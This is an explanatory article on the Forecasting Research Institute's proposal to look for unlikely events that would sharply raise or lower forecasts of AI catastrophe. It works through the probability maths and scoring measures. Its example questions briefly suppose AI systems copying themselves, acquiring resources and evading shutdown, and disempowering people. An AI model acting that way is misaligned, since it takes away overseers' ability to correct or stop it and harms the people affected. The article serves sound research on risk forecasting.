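# Red and green flags in forecasting: unlikely events that would sharply change beliefs about AI risk

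## What red and green flags are and where the idea came from

In forecasting risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a red flag is an event that a forecaster thinks unlikely but that would sharply raise their estimate of the risk if it happened. A green flag is an unlikely event that would sharply lower it. In March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how people reach their predictions, proposed looking for such events. The proposal appeared near the end of FRI's summary of a study in which people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger had argued for eight weeks and barely changed one another's views.

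### Forecasts, conditions and indicators

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for the chance that something will happen. Suppose a man about to buy an old house thinks there is a 2% chance that its foundations will fail within thirty years, while his builder, who distrusts the clay under the house, says 30%. Waiting thirty years to see who was right would help neither of them, so they look for something they can check sooner, such as whether a crack opens in the main wall this winter.

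In this example, the ultimate question, U, is whether the foundations will fail, and each man's probability that they will is his P(U). The crack is an indicator, c, with its own probability, P(c). Each man's conditional forecast, P(U|c), is the probability he would give to failure if the crack appeared. Suppose both say 40%. The buyer gave the crack only a 1% chance, and it would raise his estimate twentyfold, from 2% to 40%, so it is a red flag for him. The builder gave the crack a 60% chance, and it would raise his estimate from 30% to 40%, a change he more or less expected. Hitting solid rock when drilling a meter down would be evidence against failure. The builder gives that a 3% chance and would drop to 2% if it happened, so it is a green flag for him, while the buyer's estimate would hardly change.

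An event can change a forecast of AI risk because it is a sign of what is already happening, even if the event itself does not affect the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the FRI study, discusses the example of new rules for AI in the United States. The rules might reduce the danger, but their passage by 2030 could also mean that AI had become alarming enough to force the government to act. A forecaster might therefore raise P(U) on hearing of a safety law without thinking the law harmful. FRI's question to participants allowed either a causal or an evidential reading, but Rosenberg and colleagues believe from the written rationales that most people chose the evidential one. A flag is therefore evidence about the risk, and does not show whether anyone should try to cause or prevent the event.

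### The tournament and the adversarial collaboration

From June to October 2022, FRI researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity up to 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions. Those records are little evidence of how well they can forecast the end of the century, because the average question in the best-known comparison stayed open for 214 days, and most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical events no more than two years away.

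The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher numbers than superforecasters for other dangers, but the gap on AI stood out. FRI's research director gave figures for extinction from any source of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The participants had worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

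Commentators offered some mundane explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Others complained that team discussion had died down, or that nobody present seemed to know much about machine learning. FRI designed its next study partly to test these objections. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often under a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and the two try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

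The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with 22 participants. FRI recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and written good rationales. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom FRI expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because FRI picked the two groups for their disagreement, their medians don't show what experts in general believe.

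Before the project began, FRI asked the skeptics to read essays making the case for concern. Participants then argued mostly on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other camp. Both had to summarize the other's view and then suggest "cruxes", the questions whose answers were expected to change P(U) the most. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

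| P(U): existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The camps' median forecasts moved slightly closer, but even this overstates the effect of discussion. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the direction of their movement depends on which average is used. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six did so largely because of the news. They cited the response of policymakers, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react.

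Misunderstanding between the groups also seems a weak explanation for their disagreement. In a survey at the end, FRI asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched what the other group wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that summarizing an argument is a modest test of understanding, and a few people in each camp still felt misread. But participants spent 80 hours on the project, which makes a lasting misunderstanding less likely.

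That left the possibility that the camps had different expectations for the next few years, in which case events by 2030 would bring their views closer together. FRI found little support for this. On average, learning the answer to one of the best questions in the study would narrow the gap between a representative pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

### The proposal

"In expectation" means that FRI weighted each possible change of mind by how probable the forecasters themselves thought it was. An event that would overturn someone's view therefore counts for almost nothing if that person is sure it will not happen.

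In its list of ideas for further research, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what other measures might show how each group would update if the other group were right about an indicator's likelihood. One idea was "counterpart credences", which would combine one side's conditional forecasts with the other side's probability for the event. FRI added that "it might be useful to look for additional 'red and green flags'", meaning "events that would be large updates to one side if they happened", even very unlikely ones.

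The summary contains nothing more about the proposal, so the reasoning behind it has to be inferred from the neighboring item on the list. Suppose a skeptic gives some alarming event a 1% chance and a concerned participant gives it 25%. The skeptic thinks he will almost certainly learn nothing from waiting. But if the concerned participant's estimate is right, there is a 25% chance that the skeptic will soon have to revise his view of the whole century. Flags identify cases where a person's opinion about 2100 depends on a confident opinion about 2030.

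### Two conditions, both relative to a person

The word "additional" appears in the proposal because FRI had already found some flags, which Rosenberg and colleagues discuss in about three pages of the full report. They define red flags as events that "would be expected to substantially increase existential risk if they occurred", and green flags as those that would leave participants least concerned. Elsewhere in the report, they rank events by how worried participants would be afterward, regardless of how probable the events are.

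Under that wording, an event need not be unlikely to count as a flag. In one published example, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned forecast would drop from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a green flag, but it is also the concerned group's strongest crux among the questions due by 2030. If the same event can be both a flag and the top crux for the same group, the term "flag" adds little. It seems better to require that a flag have both a low P(c) and a large gap between P(U) and P(U|c). FRI has set no threshold for either. The gap needs some minimum size, because another of FRI's examples is a green flag for skeptics that would only lower their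 median from 0.10% to 0.09%.

Whether an event meets either condition depends partly on who is forecasting. One question in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The median skeptic gave this finding a 1% chance and would raise P(U) from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it 25%, and that group's median P(U) after such a finding would be unchanged at 25%. Individuals in the group would still move, some upward because danger had come sooner and some downward because the tests had worked. The finding is therefore a red flag for the typical skeptic but not for the typical concerned participant, whose forecast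 already takes the possibility into account.

People who agree on how likely an event is can differ on how much it would change their forecasts. Both camps saw a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. If that happened, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. The event is therefore a green flag only for the concerned camp.

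A red flag for a group may not be one for each of its members. One skeptic, who appears in the report under the alias Blake, gave the METR finding a 15% chance and would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.20% to 0.22% on seeing it. For Blake, the finding was not very unlikely and would not have changed their beliefs much, even though it is the natural example of a red flag for skeptics as a group.

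### Flags and cruxes

People confuse flags with cruxes partly because they use the word "crux" in different ways. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some people who discuss AI risk call a question a crux if its answer could lead to a large update, however improbable that answer is. FRI uses the word only for questions that score well after accounting for probability, and calls the others red flags.

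Karger made the distinction in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, using the METR question. He explained that it did not have a high "value of information" for the skeptics because they thought the finding so unlikely, though they would update a great deal if it did come. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise that to 1% after an event they give a 1% chance of happening by 2030. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to roughly 0.09% if the event does not occur. There is then a 99% chance, by their own forecast, that their estimate will change by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

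A crux is more useful than a flag for deciding which question to investigate, because it measures how much someone can expect to learn. A flag records how much a person thinks a surprising event should change their beliefs, before the event happens and when they have no particular reason to explain it away.

### What the forecasts are about

All of these numbers depend on how U is defined. In the adversarial collaboration, U was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which FRI defined as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that, starting before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. AI counted as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances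 in AI after 2022. Nobody will be able to check the million-year conditions, which is one more reason to want indicators that people can check.

FRI's other study, the AI Conditional Trees project, arranges experts' conditional forecasts into a branching tree. It uses a different U, a human population below 5,000. Each definition includes outcomes that the other excludes. If 100,000 people survived an AI disaster and the population never grew beyond that, it would count as an existential catastrophe in the collaboration but not in the trees study. A crash to 3,000 people followed by a recovery within a few centuries would count only in the trees study.

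Forecasts in this field can shift a good deal depending on how the outcome is defined. FRI asked the same 22 people how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The skeptics' figure was ten times their original one for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was only modestly higher than its original. Many skeptics held that killing nearly everyone is far harder than killing most people. Proof that an AI could start a pandemic lethal to city dwellers, but not to people in remote places, might therefore be a red flag for a skeptic considering the 60% question but barely change the same skeptic's forecast of extinction.

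## How large an update an unlikely event can produce

The three forecasts behind a flag, P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), constrain one another, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely cannot also think they are fairly likely to soon see something that changes their mind.

### Today's estimate as an average

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 10% chance. If it happens, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 11%, and if it doesn't, at 1%. Her estimate today has to be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is: 10% of 11 plus 90% of 1, which makes 2%. In symbols,

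P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls it "mixing". *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains that, before evidence arrives, the average of the estimates a person might hold afterward, weighted by probability, must equal their current estimate. A small chance of a large move one way must therefore be balanced by a large chance of a small move the other way. In the example, the forecaster's estimate has a 10% chance of rising by nine percentage points and a 90% chance of falling by one, so the expected change is zero.

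The rule applies to one person's forecasts at one time. A group's median forecasts can violate it, because the median answers to three questions may come from three different people.

### The ceiling on relative risk

Neither part of the sum can be negative. So P(c) × P(U|c), the part of the risk that comes with the event, can be at most P(U). Dividing both sides by P(c) and by P(U) gives a limit on relative risk, the factor by which the event multiplies the estimate:

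P(U|c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c).

If an event would double someone's estimate, that person can consider the event at most 50% likely. The limit is 10% for a tenfold rise and 1% for a hundredfold rise. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the report on FRI's trees study, gives the same limit in a footnote. The study's survey also checked each answer against the limit and asked forecasters to revise any that broke it.

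Most events fall short of the ceiling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. People aged 75 or over made up about 6% of the population, so learning that the person was in that group could have multiplied the estimate by at most 16.6. It actually raised the estimate by a factor of about 9.4, to 8.2%, because only 57% of the deaths were in that group. The update would have reached the ceiling only if everyone who died had been 75 or over. Similarly, a red flag reaches its ceiling only for someone who believes that the catastrophe cannot happen unless the flag appears first.

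The ceiling can also show how unlikely some forecasters must have thought an event was. In the interviews for the trees study, experts had to name events they thought at least 10% likely, so the first event in an expert's chain could multiply that expert's P(U) by ten at most. Superforecasters, whose mean P(U) was 0.25%, later rated some of the resulting questions. Their average relative risk was 13.4 for a question about AI systems stopping large numbers of people from voting, traveling or using their money by 2030, and 23.2 for one about AI causing mass deaths by 2050 while the response proved ineffective. If the answers were coherent, at least one superforecaster must have given the first event a chance of 7.5% or less, and at least one must have given the second 4.3% or less.

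The limit covers all of a skeptic's red flags together, so a long list of rare ones can't add up to a higher chance of being persuaded than the limit allows. Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), states the limit for everything a person might ever learn: there should never be more than a 1-in-x chance that an estimate will rise x-fold. This holds because "my estimate reaches 20%" can itself be treated as the event c, whatever causes it. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's risk estimate of one in five million. Anyone who holds that view should allow at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%.

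### From 0.12% to 20%

Suppose an event would move a skeptic from 0.12%, her camp's final median in the adversarial collaboration, to the concerned camp's 20%. The following figures are arithmetic, not forecasts by the study's participants.

The skeptic's estimate implies that catastrophe happens in 12 of 10,000 equally likely futures. If the event would raise her estimate to 20%, then one in five of the futures containing it must end in catastrophe. Even if the event happens in all 12 catastrophic futures, it can happen in at most 60 futures in total. She must therefore think the event is at most 0.6% likely.

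The same count shows how strong the evidence is. At the ceiling, the event occurs in all 12 of the futures with a catastrophe and in 48 of the 9,988 without one, or about 0.48%. It is therefore about 208 times as likely in the futures with a catastrophe. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the event if U is true divided by its probability if U is false. The odds of U are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after the evidence equal their odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The ratio of the new odds to the old is called the Bayes factor, and it equals the likelihood ratio when U and its negation are the only hypotheses. The skeptic starts with odds of about 1 to 832 and ends with odds of 1 to 4, a 208-fold increase. An event rarer than 0.6% would still need a likelihood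 ratio of about 208 to produce the same update, so it would have to be even rarer in the futures without a catastrophe.

Few events that could happen by 2030 are plausibly 208 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming by 2100 than if it isn't. Such an event would almost never happen in a world that turns out fine. An event can be alarming, and even necessary for a catastrophe, without meeting this condition. For example, a dangerous capability doesn't meet it if most skeptics expect AI to acquire that capability at some point and expect people to manage it.

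Such an event would widen the gap between the two camps if they agreed on how strong the evidence was. Multiplying a concerned participant's odds by the same factor of 208 raises the estimate from 20% to 98%. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 20%, so the gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 78. The camps would converge only if the concerned saw the event as weaker evidence than the skeptics did. The medians on METR's self-copying question show this pattern, since only the skeptics' median would move.

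### Why reassurance can be more likely than alarm

To lower a concerned participant's forecast from 20% to 0.12%, the evidence must be as strong as before but in the opposite direction, so it must be 208 times likelier in futures without a catastrophe than in futures with one. However, the limit on how probable the event can be is very different.

Of her 10,000 futures, 2,000 end in catastrophe and 8,000 do not. A reassuring event could occur in all 8,000 safe futures and in about 10 of the catastrophic ones. It would then be about 80% likely, and seeing it would lower her probability of catastrophe to 0.12%. This extreme case is odd, because the absence of the event would make catastrophe certain. In a more believable case, the event has a 50% chance and would also take her to 0.12%. Its absence would then take her to about 40%, so her average probability is still 20%.

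The ceiling still applies, but it limits rises in probability, and when P(U) falls, the probability that U does *not* happen rises. For the concerned participant, that probability goes from 80% to 99.88%, less than a 1.25-fold increase, whereas the skeptic's P(U) had to grow 167-fold.

So a large red flag for a skeptic has to be rare, while an event that would greatly reassure someone who puts the risk at 20% may be rare or common. A common one would be a candidate for a crux rather than a flag in the sense used here. The concerned camp's green flag about solving the alignment problem had a probability of 5%, but it could have been much more likely. For one person, whose estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2% if the event happened, its probability could have been as high as about 77%.

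The asymmetry depends on where someone starts, and it reverses for people who are nearly sure of catastrophe. As Carlsmith points out, someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should put the chance of ever dropping to 99% below about 1%, so they should expect all large green flags to be rare.

### When the event does not happen

A forecaster who names an unlikely event will most likely end up watching it fail to happen. Rearranging the averaging identity gives the estimate she should hold then:

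P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)].

The most important quantity here is the share of the skeptic's total risk that comes from cases where the event happens, which is P(c) × P(U|c) divided by P(U). The table shows this share for a skeptic whose P(U) is 0.12% and an event that would raise her estimate to 20%, using four invented values for the event's probability.

| Chance of the event | Share of her risk that runs through it | Her estimate if it does not happen |
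|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.118% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.100% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 0.060% |
| 0.6% | 100% | 0% |

The event would be equally shocking in all four rows. Its absence means almost nothing in the first row but should halve her estimate in the third, even though she was already 99.7% sure the event wouldn't happen. That halving is easy to overlook because it is a change of only 0.06 percentage points. The American mortality figures work the same way. Learning that the person was under 75, which was 94% likely, would have cut the chance of death from 0.87% to 0.40%, because more than half of the deaths were among people 75 or older.

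The absence of a less extreme event can be about as informative as its occurrence. To show how informative the best questions in the collaboration were, the Forecasting Research Institute described two hypothetical participants, each considering an event with a 20% chance. A skeptic who put the risk at 1% would go up to 3.37% if the event happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. Two-thirds of the skeptic's original estimate comes from scenarios in which the event happens, so either outcome changes the estimate by a large factor. A concerned participant who put the risk at 25% would drop to 6.2% if a reassuring event happened, but rise only to 29.7% if it didn't.

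The Forecasting Research Institute also expected the concerned group to be less worried if METR's tests found no dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030, since AI would then have advanced for years without showing them. Yet the group's median forecast would not have risen if the tests had found such capabilities. No single person could consistently respond in both ways, because anyone whose estimate would stay the same after the tests found dangerous capabilities must also keep it the same if they found none. The members who would be reassured if the tests found none must therefore be ones who would be more worried if the tests found some, and the group's median does not show their response.

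How much a forecaster should conclude from silence also depends on whether anyone was looking. Demski (2019) argues in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the alternative to observing some evidence is not observing it, which is different from observing the opposite. If no report of a self-copying AI appears by 2030, it may be because no system can copy itself or because nobody ran a good enough test. The second possibility makes the silence weaker evidence of safety, and a forecaster should allow for that in her conditional forecasts.

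Forecasters also learn gradually that an event has not happened. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes questions about whether something that could occur on any day, such as the death of a head of state, will occur before a deadline. A good forecaster keeps lowering the probability as the deadline approaches without the event. A skeptic waiting for a red flag should likewise lower P(U) a little each year that passes without one, instead of making the whole adjustment at the deadline.

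### How to measure a sharp shift

Whether a change in someone's estimate counts as sharp depends on the scale used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of measures, differences and ratios, and each can use either probabilities or odds. The following table applies the main ones to some changes in P(U). Log-odds here are the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 1 means the odds have grown tenfold.

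| Change in P(U) | Percentage points | Relative risk | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% to 20% | +19.88 | 167 | × 208 | +2.32 |
| 20% to 0.12% | −19.88 | 0.006 | ÷ 208 | −2.32 |
| 0.1% to 1% | +0.9 | 10 | × 10.1 | +1.00 |
| 20% to 90% | +70 | 4.5 | × 36 | +1.56 |
| 0.10% to 0.09% | −0.01 | 0.9 | ÷ 1.11 | −0.05 |

Percentage points suit decisions in which the benefit of acting grows in proportion to the risk. But the typical skeptic puts the risk at only about 0.1%, so their estimate can fall by no more than about a tenth of a point, and hardly any event could count as a green flag on that scale. A tenfold rise from 0.1% also looks trivial because it is only 0.9 points, though the skeptic might consider it their biggest change of mind in years.

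Relative risk, the measure in the trees study, captures that tenfold rise but understates large increases from a higher starting point. Because probabilities stop at 100%, a person at 20% can never have a relative risk above 5. Going from 20% to 90% would be a complete change of outlook, but its relative risk is 4.5, less than half that of the skeptic's move from 0.1% to 1%. The measure also depends on whether it is calculated for catastrophe or survival. The fall from 20% to 0.12% divides the probability of catastrophe by 167 but multiplies the probability of survival by only 1.25.

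Log-odds avoid this problem. Moving from 0.12% to 20% and moving back are equal and opposite changes, and the size of each is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how strong the person takes the evidence to be. Log-odds are therefore the best of these scales for comparing flags between people who start far apart. However, they don't show whether a change matters in practice. A person who went from one in a billion to one in a million would have moved by three units but would have no new reason to behave differently. It therefore seems sensible to report both a flag's size in log-odds and the two probabilities.

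### Whether anyone can expect to be surprised

One objection to listing events that would change one's beliefs is that a rational person who knows some event would make her more worried should, it seems, be more worried already, just as investors who know that a share price will rise bid it up today. On this view, a list of red flags is a list of updates she has failed to make.

One reason not to raise a risk estimate before an unlikely event happens is that the estimate already includes the event, weighted by its probability. If a forecaster gives the event a 0.3% chance and would raise her estimate to 20% if it happened, it contributes 0.06 percentage points to her current estimate of 0.12%. Raising the estimate in advance would count the event twice.

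The objection also mistakes the rule for a claim that nobody should be able to predict the *direction* in which they will update. The rule requires only that the possible changes, weighted by probability, average to zero. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise to 100%, but she cannot adopt that figure now, because there is a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero. Lewis makes the same argument about forecasts that drift steadily one way, which some commentators had taken for a sign of irrationality. A skeptic with red flags can also predict her direction quite well, since she will probably see none of them and become slightly more skeptical.

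People can sometimes expect to become more worried about something they think unlikely. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. One waterfall in ten would be deadly. The passenger's chance of dying is 8% at the start, and after a mile it will probably be 10%, because she will probably see no sign. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive, and sees a small risk if it does, may be in the same position. An event with an 80% chance can raise an estimate at most 1.25-fold, which is the increase from 8% to 10%. If the passenger's estimate jumped to 50% on seeing no sign, either she had learned something else or her first estimate was wrong.

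The objection does apply to people whose estimates break the ceiling. Carlsmith admits to something close to this. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together, these figures implied that he would be about 92% confident that things would go well when faced with such systems, but he realized that he expected to be far more frightened than that. He concluded that 5% had been too low.

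A conditional forecast should be the estimate someone thinks the event would *justify*, which may differ from the one they expect to hold afterward. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of a crash will go up once she boards, and she is right to ignore that now. With conditional forecasts defined this way, anyone can run the check on their own flags. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, but would go to 20% after an event she considers 5% likely, is already committed to a risk of at least 1%, more than eight times her stated estimate. She has to raise that estimate, decide that the event is less likely than she thought, or accept that it would not justify going to 20%.

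## How flags and other questions are ranked

A search for flags turns up more events than anyone can follow. Participants and staff in the adversarial collaboration came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the trees study produced 75 finished questions from 24 interviews. FRI ranked the questions in both studies by a score that combines how much a forecaster would update with the probability that forecaster gives the event. Some flags score very high and others close to zero, and the scores also depend on how FRI averaged people's answers.

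### Value of information

FRI calls the score "value of information" (VOI). McCaslin and colleagues define it as the improvement in log score on U that a forecaster expects from learning whether c happened. A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance scores much better than someone who gave it 0.1% if it happens, and slightly worse if it doesn't.

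Suppose evidence moves a forecaster from an old estimate q to a new estimate p. If p is right, the average improvement in her log score is

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence and use it to measure how different one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two estimates are equal and grows as they move apart. VOI takes the divergence for each possible answer and averages the two, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

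VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c)‖P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c)‖P(U)].

FRI asked people for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and worked out P(U|not c) from the other three.

No question can tell a forecaster more about U than the answer to U itself. The VOI of that answer is the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain she is today:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U).

Dividing VOI by H(U) gives the "percent of maximum" (POM VOI). If a question has a POM VOI of 5%, the forecaster expects its answer to remove 5% of her uncertainty about U. FRI has published a spreadsheet and an R package that do these calculations.

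Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This gives the question a POM VOI of 2.08%, similar to the scores of the concerned camp's best questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence for the change from 15% to 18% is almost nine times larger. The doubling scores higher only when the divergence is divided by each person's entropy, at 4.9% against 0.8%. For the same reason, raw VOI is useless for comparing the camps. The highest possible VOI is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, a seventyfold difference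 that has nothing to do with the quality of the questions.

### A red flag with a high score

One of the eight superforecasters in the trees study named a very clear red flag. It was the loss of voting, travel or money to AI systems, which FRI labeled "administrative disempowerment". This forecaster gave it a 0.5% chance but would go from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues report a POM VOI of 25% for this answer. The formulas above reproduce that figure, here with base-10 logarithms, though any base gives the same percentage:

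1. If the event does not happen, the estimate falls to (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. The divergence if it happens is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999), which is 0.200 − 0.041, or 0.159.
3. The divergence if it does not happen is only 0.000066.
4. VOI is therefore 0.005 × 0.159 + 0.995 × 0.000066, or 0.00086.
5. The entropy of U at 0.1% is 0.00343.
6. Dividing 0.00086 by 0.00343 gives 25%.

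The 25% is an average over both answers. If the event happened, this superforecaster would become much less certain, because a probability of 10% leaves far more uncertainty than one of 0.1%. The entropy would rise about fortyfold. A note in McCaslin and colleagues' appendix equates the divergence after a positive answer with a fall in entropy, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

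The score is so high because half of this person's 0.1% total risk comes from scenarios where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The next table varies only the event's probability and keeps the jump from 0.1% to 10%. All the cases except the 0.5% row are invented.

| Chance of the event | Share of total risk that comes with it | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4.7% |
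| 0.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 100% | 59% |

The event is an equally dramatic red flag in every row, because it would always multiply the estimate by 100. But in the first row its score is so low that a much less dramatic question could easily rank higher. How unlikely an event must be to score poorly depends on the person's P(U). When the total risk is 0.1%, an event with a probability of 0.5% still scores well. For this forecaster, POM VOI is roughly half the share of risk that comes with the event, except near the ceiling, where it is somewhat more.

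### Why green flags score lower

Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% gives a reassuring event a 2% chance and would drop to 2.5% if it happened, a tenfold fall that would completely change her outlook. The divergence if the event happens is 0.086, and multiplying by its 2% chance gives 0.0017. If the event does not happen, she rises to 25.5%, which adds almost nothing to the expected divergence. Dividing by the entropy of her initial forecast, 0.244, gives a POM VOI of 0.7%. A skeptic who also gives an event a 2% chance, but would rise tenfold from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, gets a POM VOI of 3.8%.

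Even if the green event lowered her estimate to zero, it would score only about 1%. For a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1%, a red event with a 2% chance can score as much as 50%, if it would raise the estimate to 5% and no catastrophe could happen without it. The scores differ because a rare event can account for nearly all of a very small risk but only a little of a 75% chance that things go well.

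Green flags can still rank fairly high when the other questions score low. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median POM VOI of 1.51% for the concerned camp's green flag about solving alignment, among that camp's highest scores for questions due by 2030. But ranking by VOI alone would tend to place red flags for skeptics above green flags for the concerned, even if the events were equally rare and multiplied or divided the estimates by the same factor.

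Value of information (VOI) is a good guide to which cruxes to investigate, but a poor filter for flags. It weights each change in belief by the probability of the event that would cause it, so an unlikely event scores low even if it would change beliefs sharply.

### Value of discrimination

FRI's other measure, "value of discrimination" (VOD), concerns pairs of people. It is the amount by which learning about c should reduce their disagreement. FRI measures the disagreement, D, by asking what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's estimate, if the other were right. For two people with estimates a and b,

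D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a),

and

VOD = D now − [P\*(c) × D if c happens + P\*(not c) × D if it does not].

A positive VOD means the two people expect to end up closer together, and a negative VOD means they expect to end up further apart. Dividing VOD by D now gives POM VOD. The two people usually disagree about how likely c is, so P\*(c) is a compromise. FRI converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the two odds (the square root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability.

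Rosenberg and colleagues use METR's self-copying question to compare Blake, the skeptic for whom it was not a red flag, with a concerned participant, alias Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.20% and the probability of the finding at 15%, while Yael puts them at 22.9% and 31.5%. The compromise probability of the finding is 22.17%. A positive finding would increase their disagreement, moving Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. Otherwise their disagreement would shrink, with Blake at 0.196% and Yael at 19.4%. Less disagreement is the more likely outcome, so POM VOD is positive, at 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues also use these two people to estimate that the gap between a representative pair would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so they seem to have reduced the 22.7-point gap by 5.35%, even though that percentage was calculated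 from divergences.

The compromise matters most when one side thinks an event is nearly impossible. If a skeptic says 0.5% and an expert 37%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 5.2%, while a plain average would give almost 19%. If the skeptic instead says 0.01%, the compromise falls to 0.8%. A skeptic can push a red flag down the VOD ranking just by being very confident that it won't happen.

Green flags score even lower. All five events that Rosenberg and colleagues list as green flags, for either camp, have a negative median VOD. One example is the question about alignment researchers halving their risk estimates. A concerned participant called Riley, whose risk estimate was 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened, or rise to 33.8% if it didn't. A skeptic called Claire, whose risk estimate was 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and would not move either way. POM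 VOD for the pair was −10.33%, so they expected to disagree more after learning the answer. Nearly all of that comes from the compromise probability, which is 4.8%. With Riley's own 20%, the figure would be about −0.3%. Claire's low forecast pulls the compromise probability down, which puts more weight on the outcome where the event doesn't happen and Riley's estimate moves further from Claire's.

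### One voice in eight

Whether an event is a flag depends on the person, but both studies mostly ranked questions for groups. McCaslin and colleagues report an average relative risk of 13.4 among superforecasters for the disempowerment event, and most of that comes from one of the eight forecasters. That forecaster's relative risk was 100, which adds 12.5 to the average. The other seven averaged about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. These seven also thought the event much more likely than the outlier did, at 18% on average, so for most of them it was neither very surprising nor very informative.

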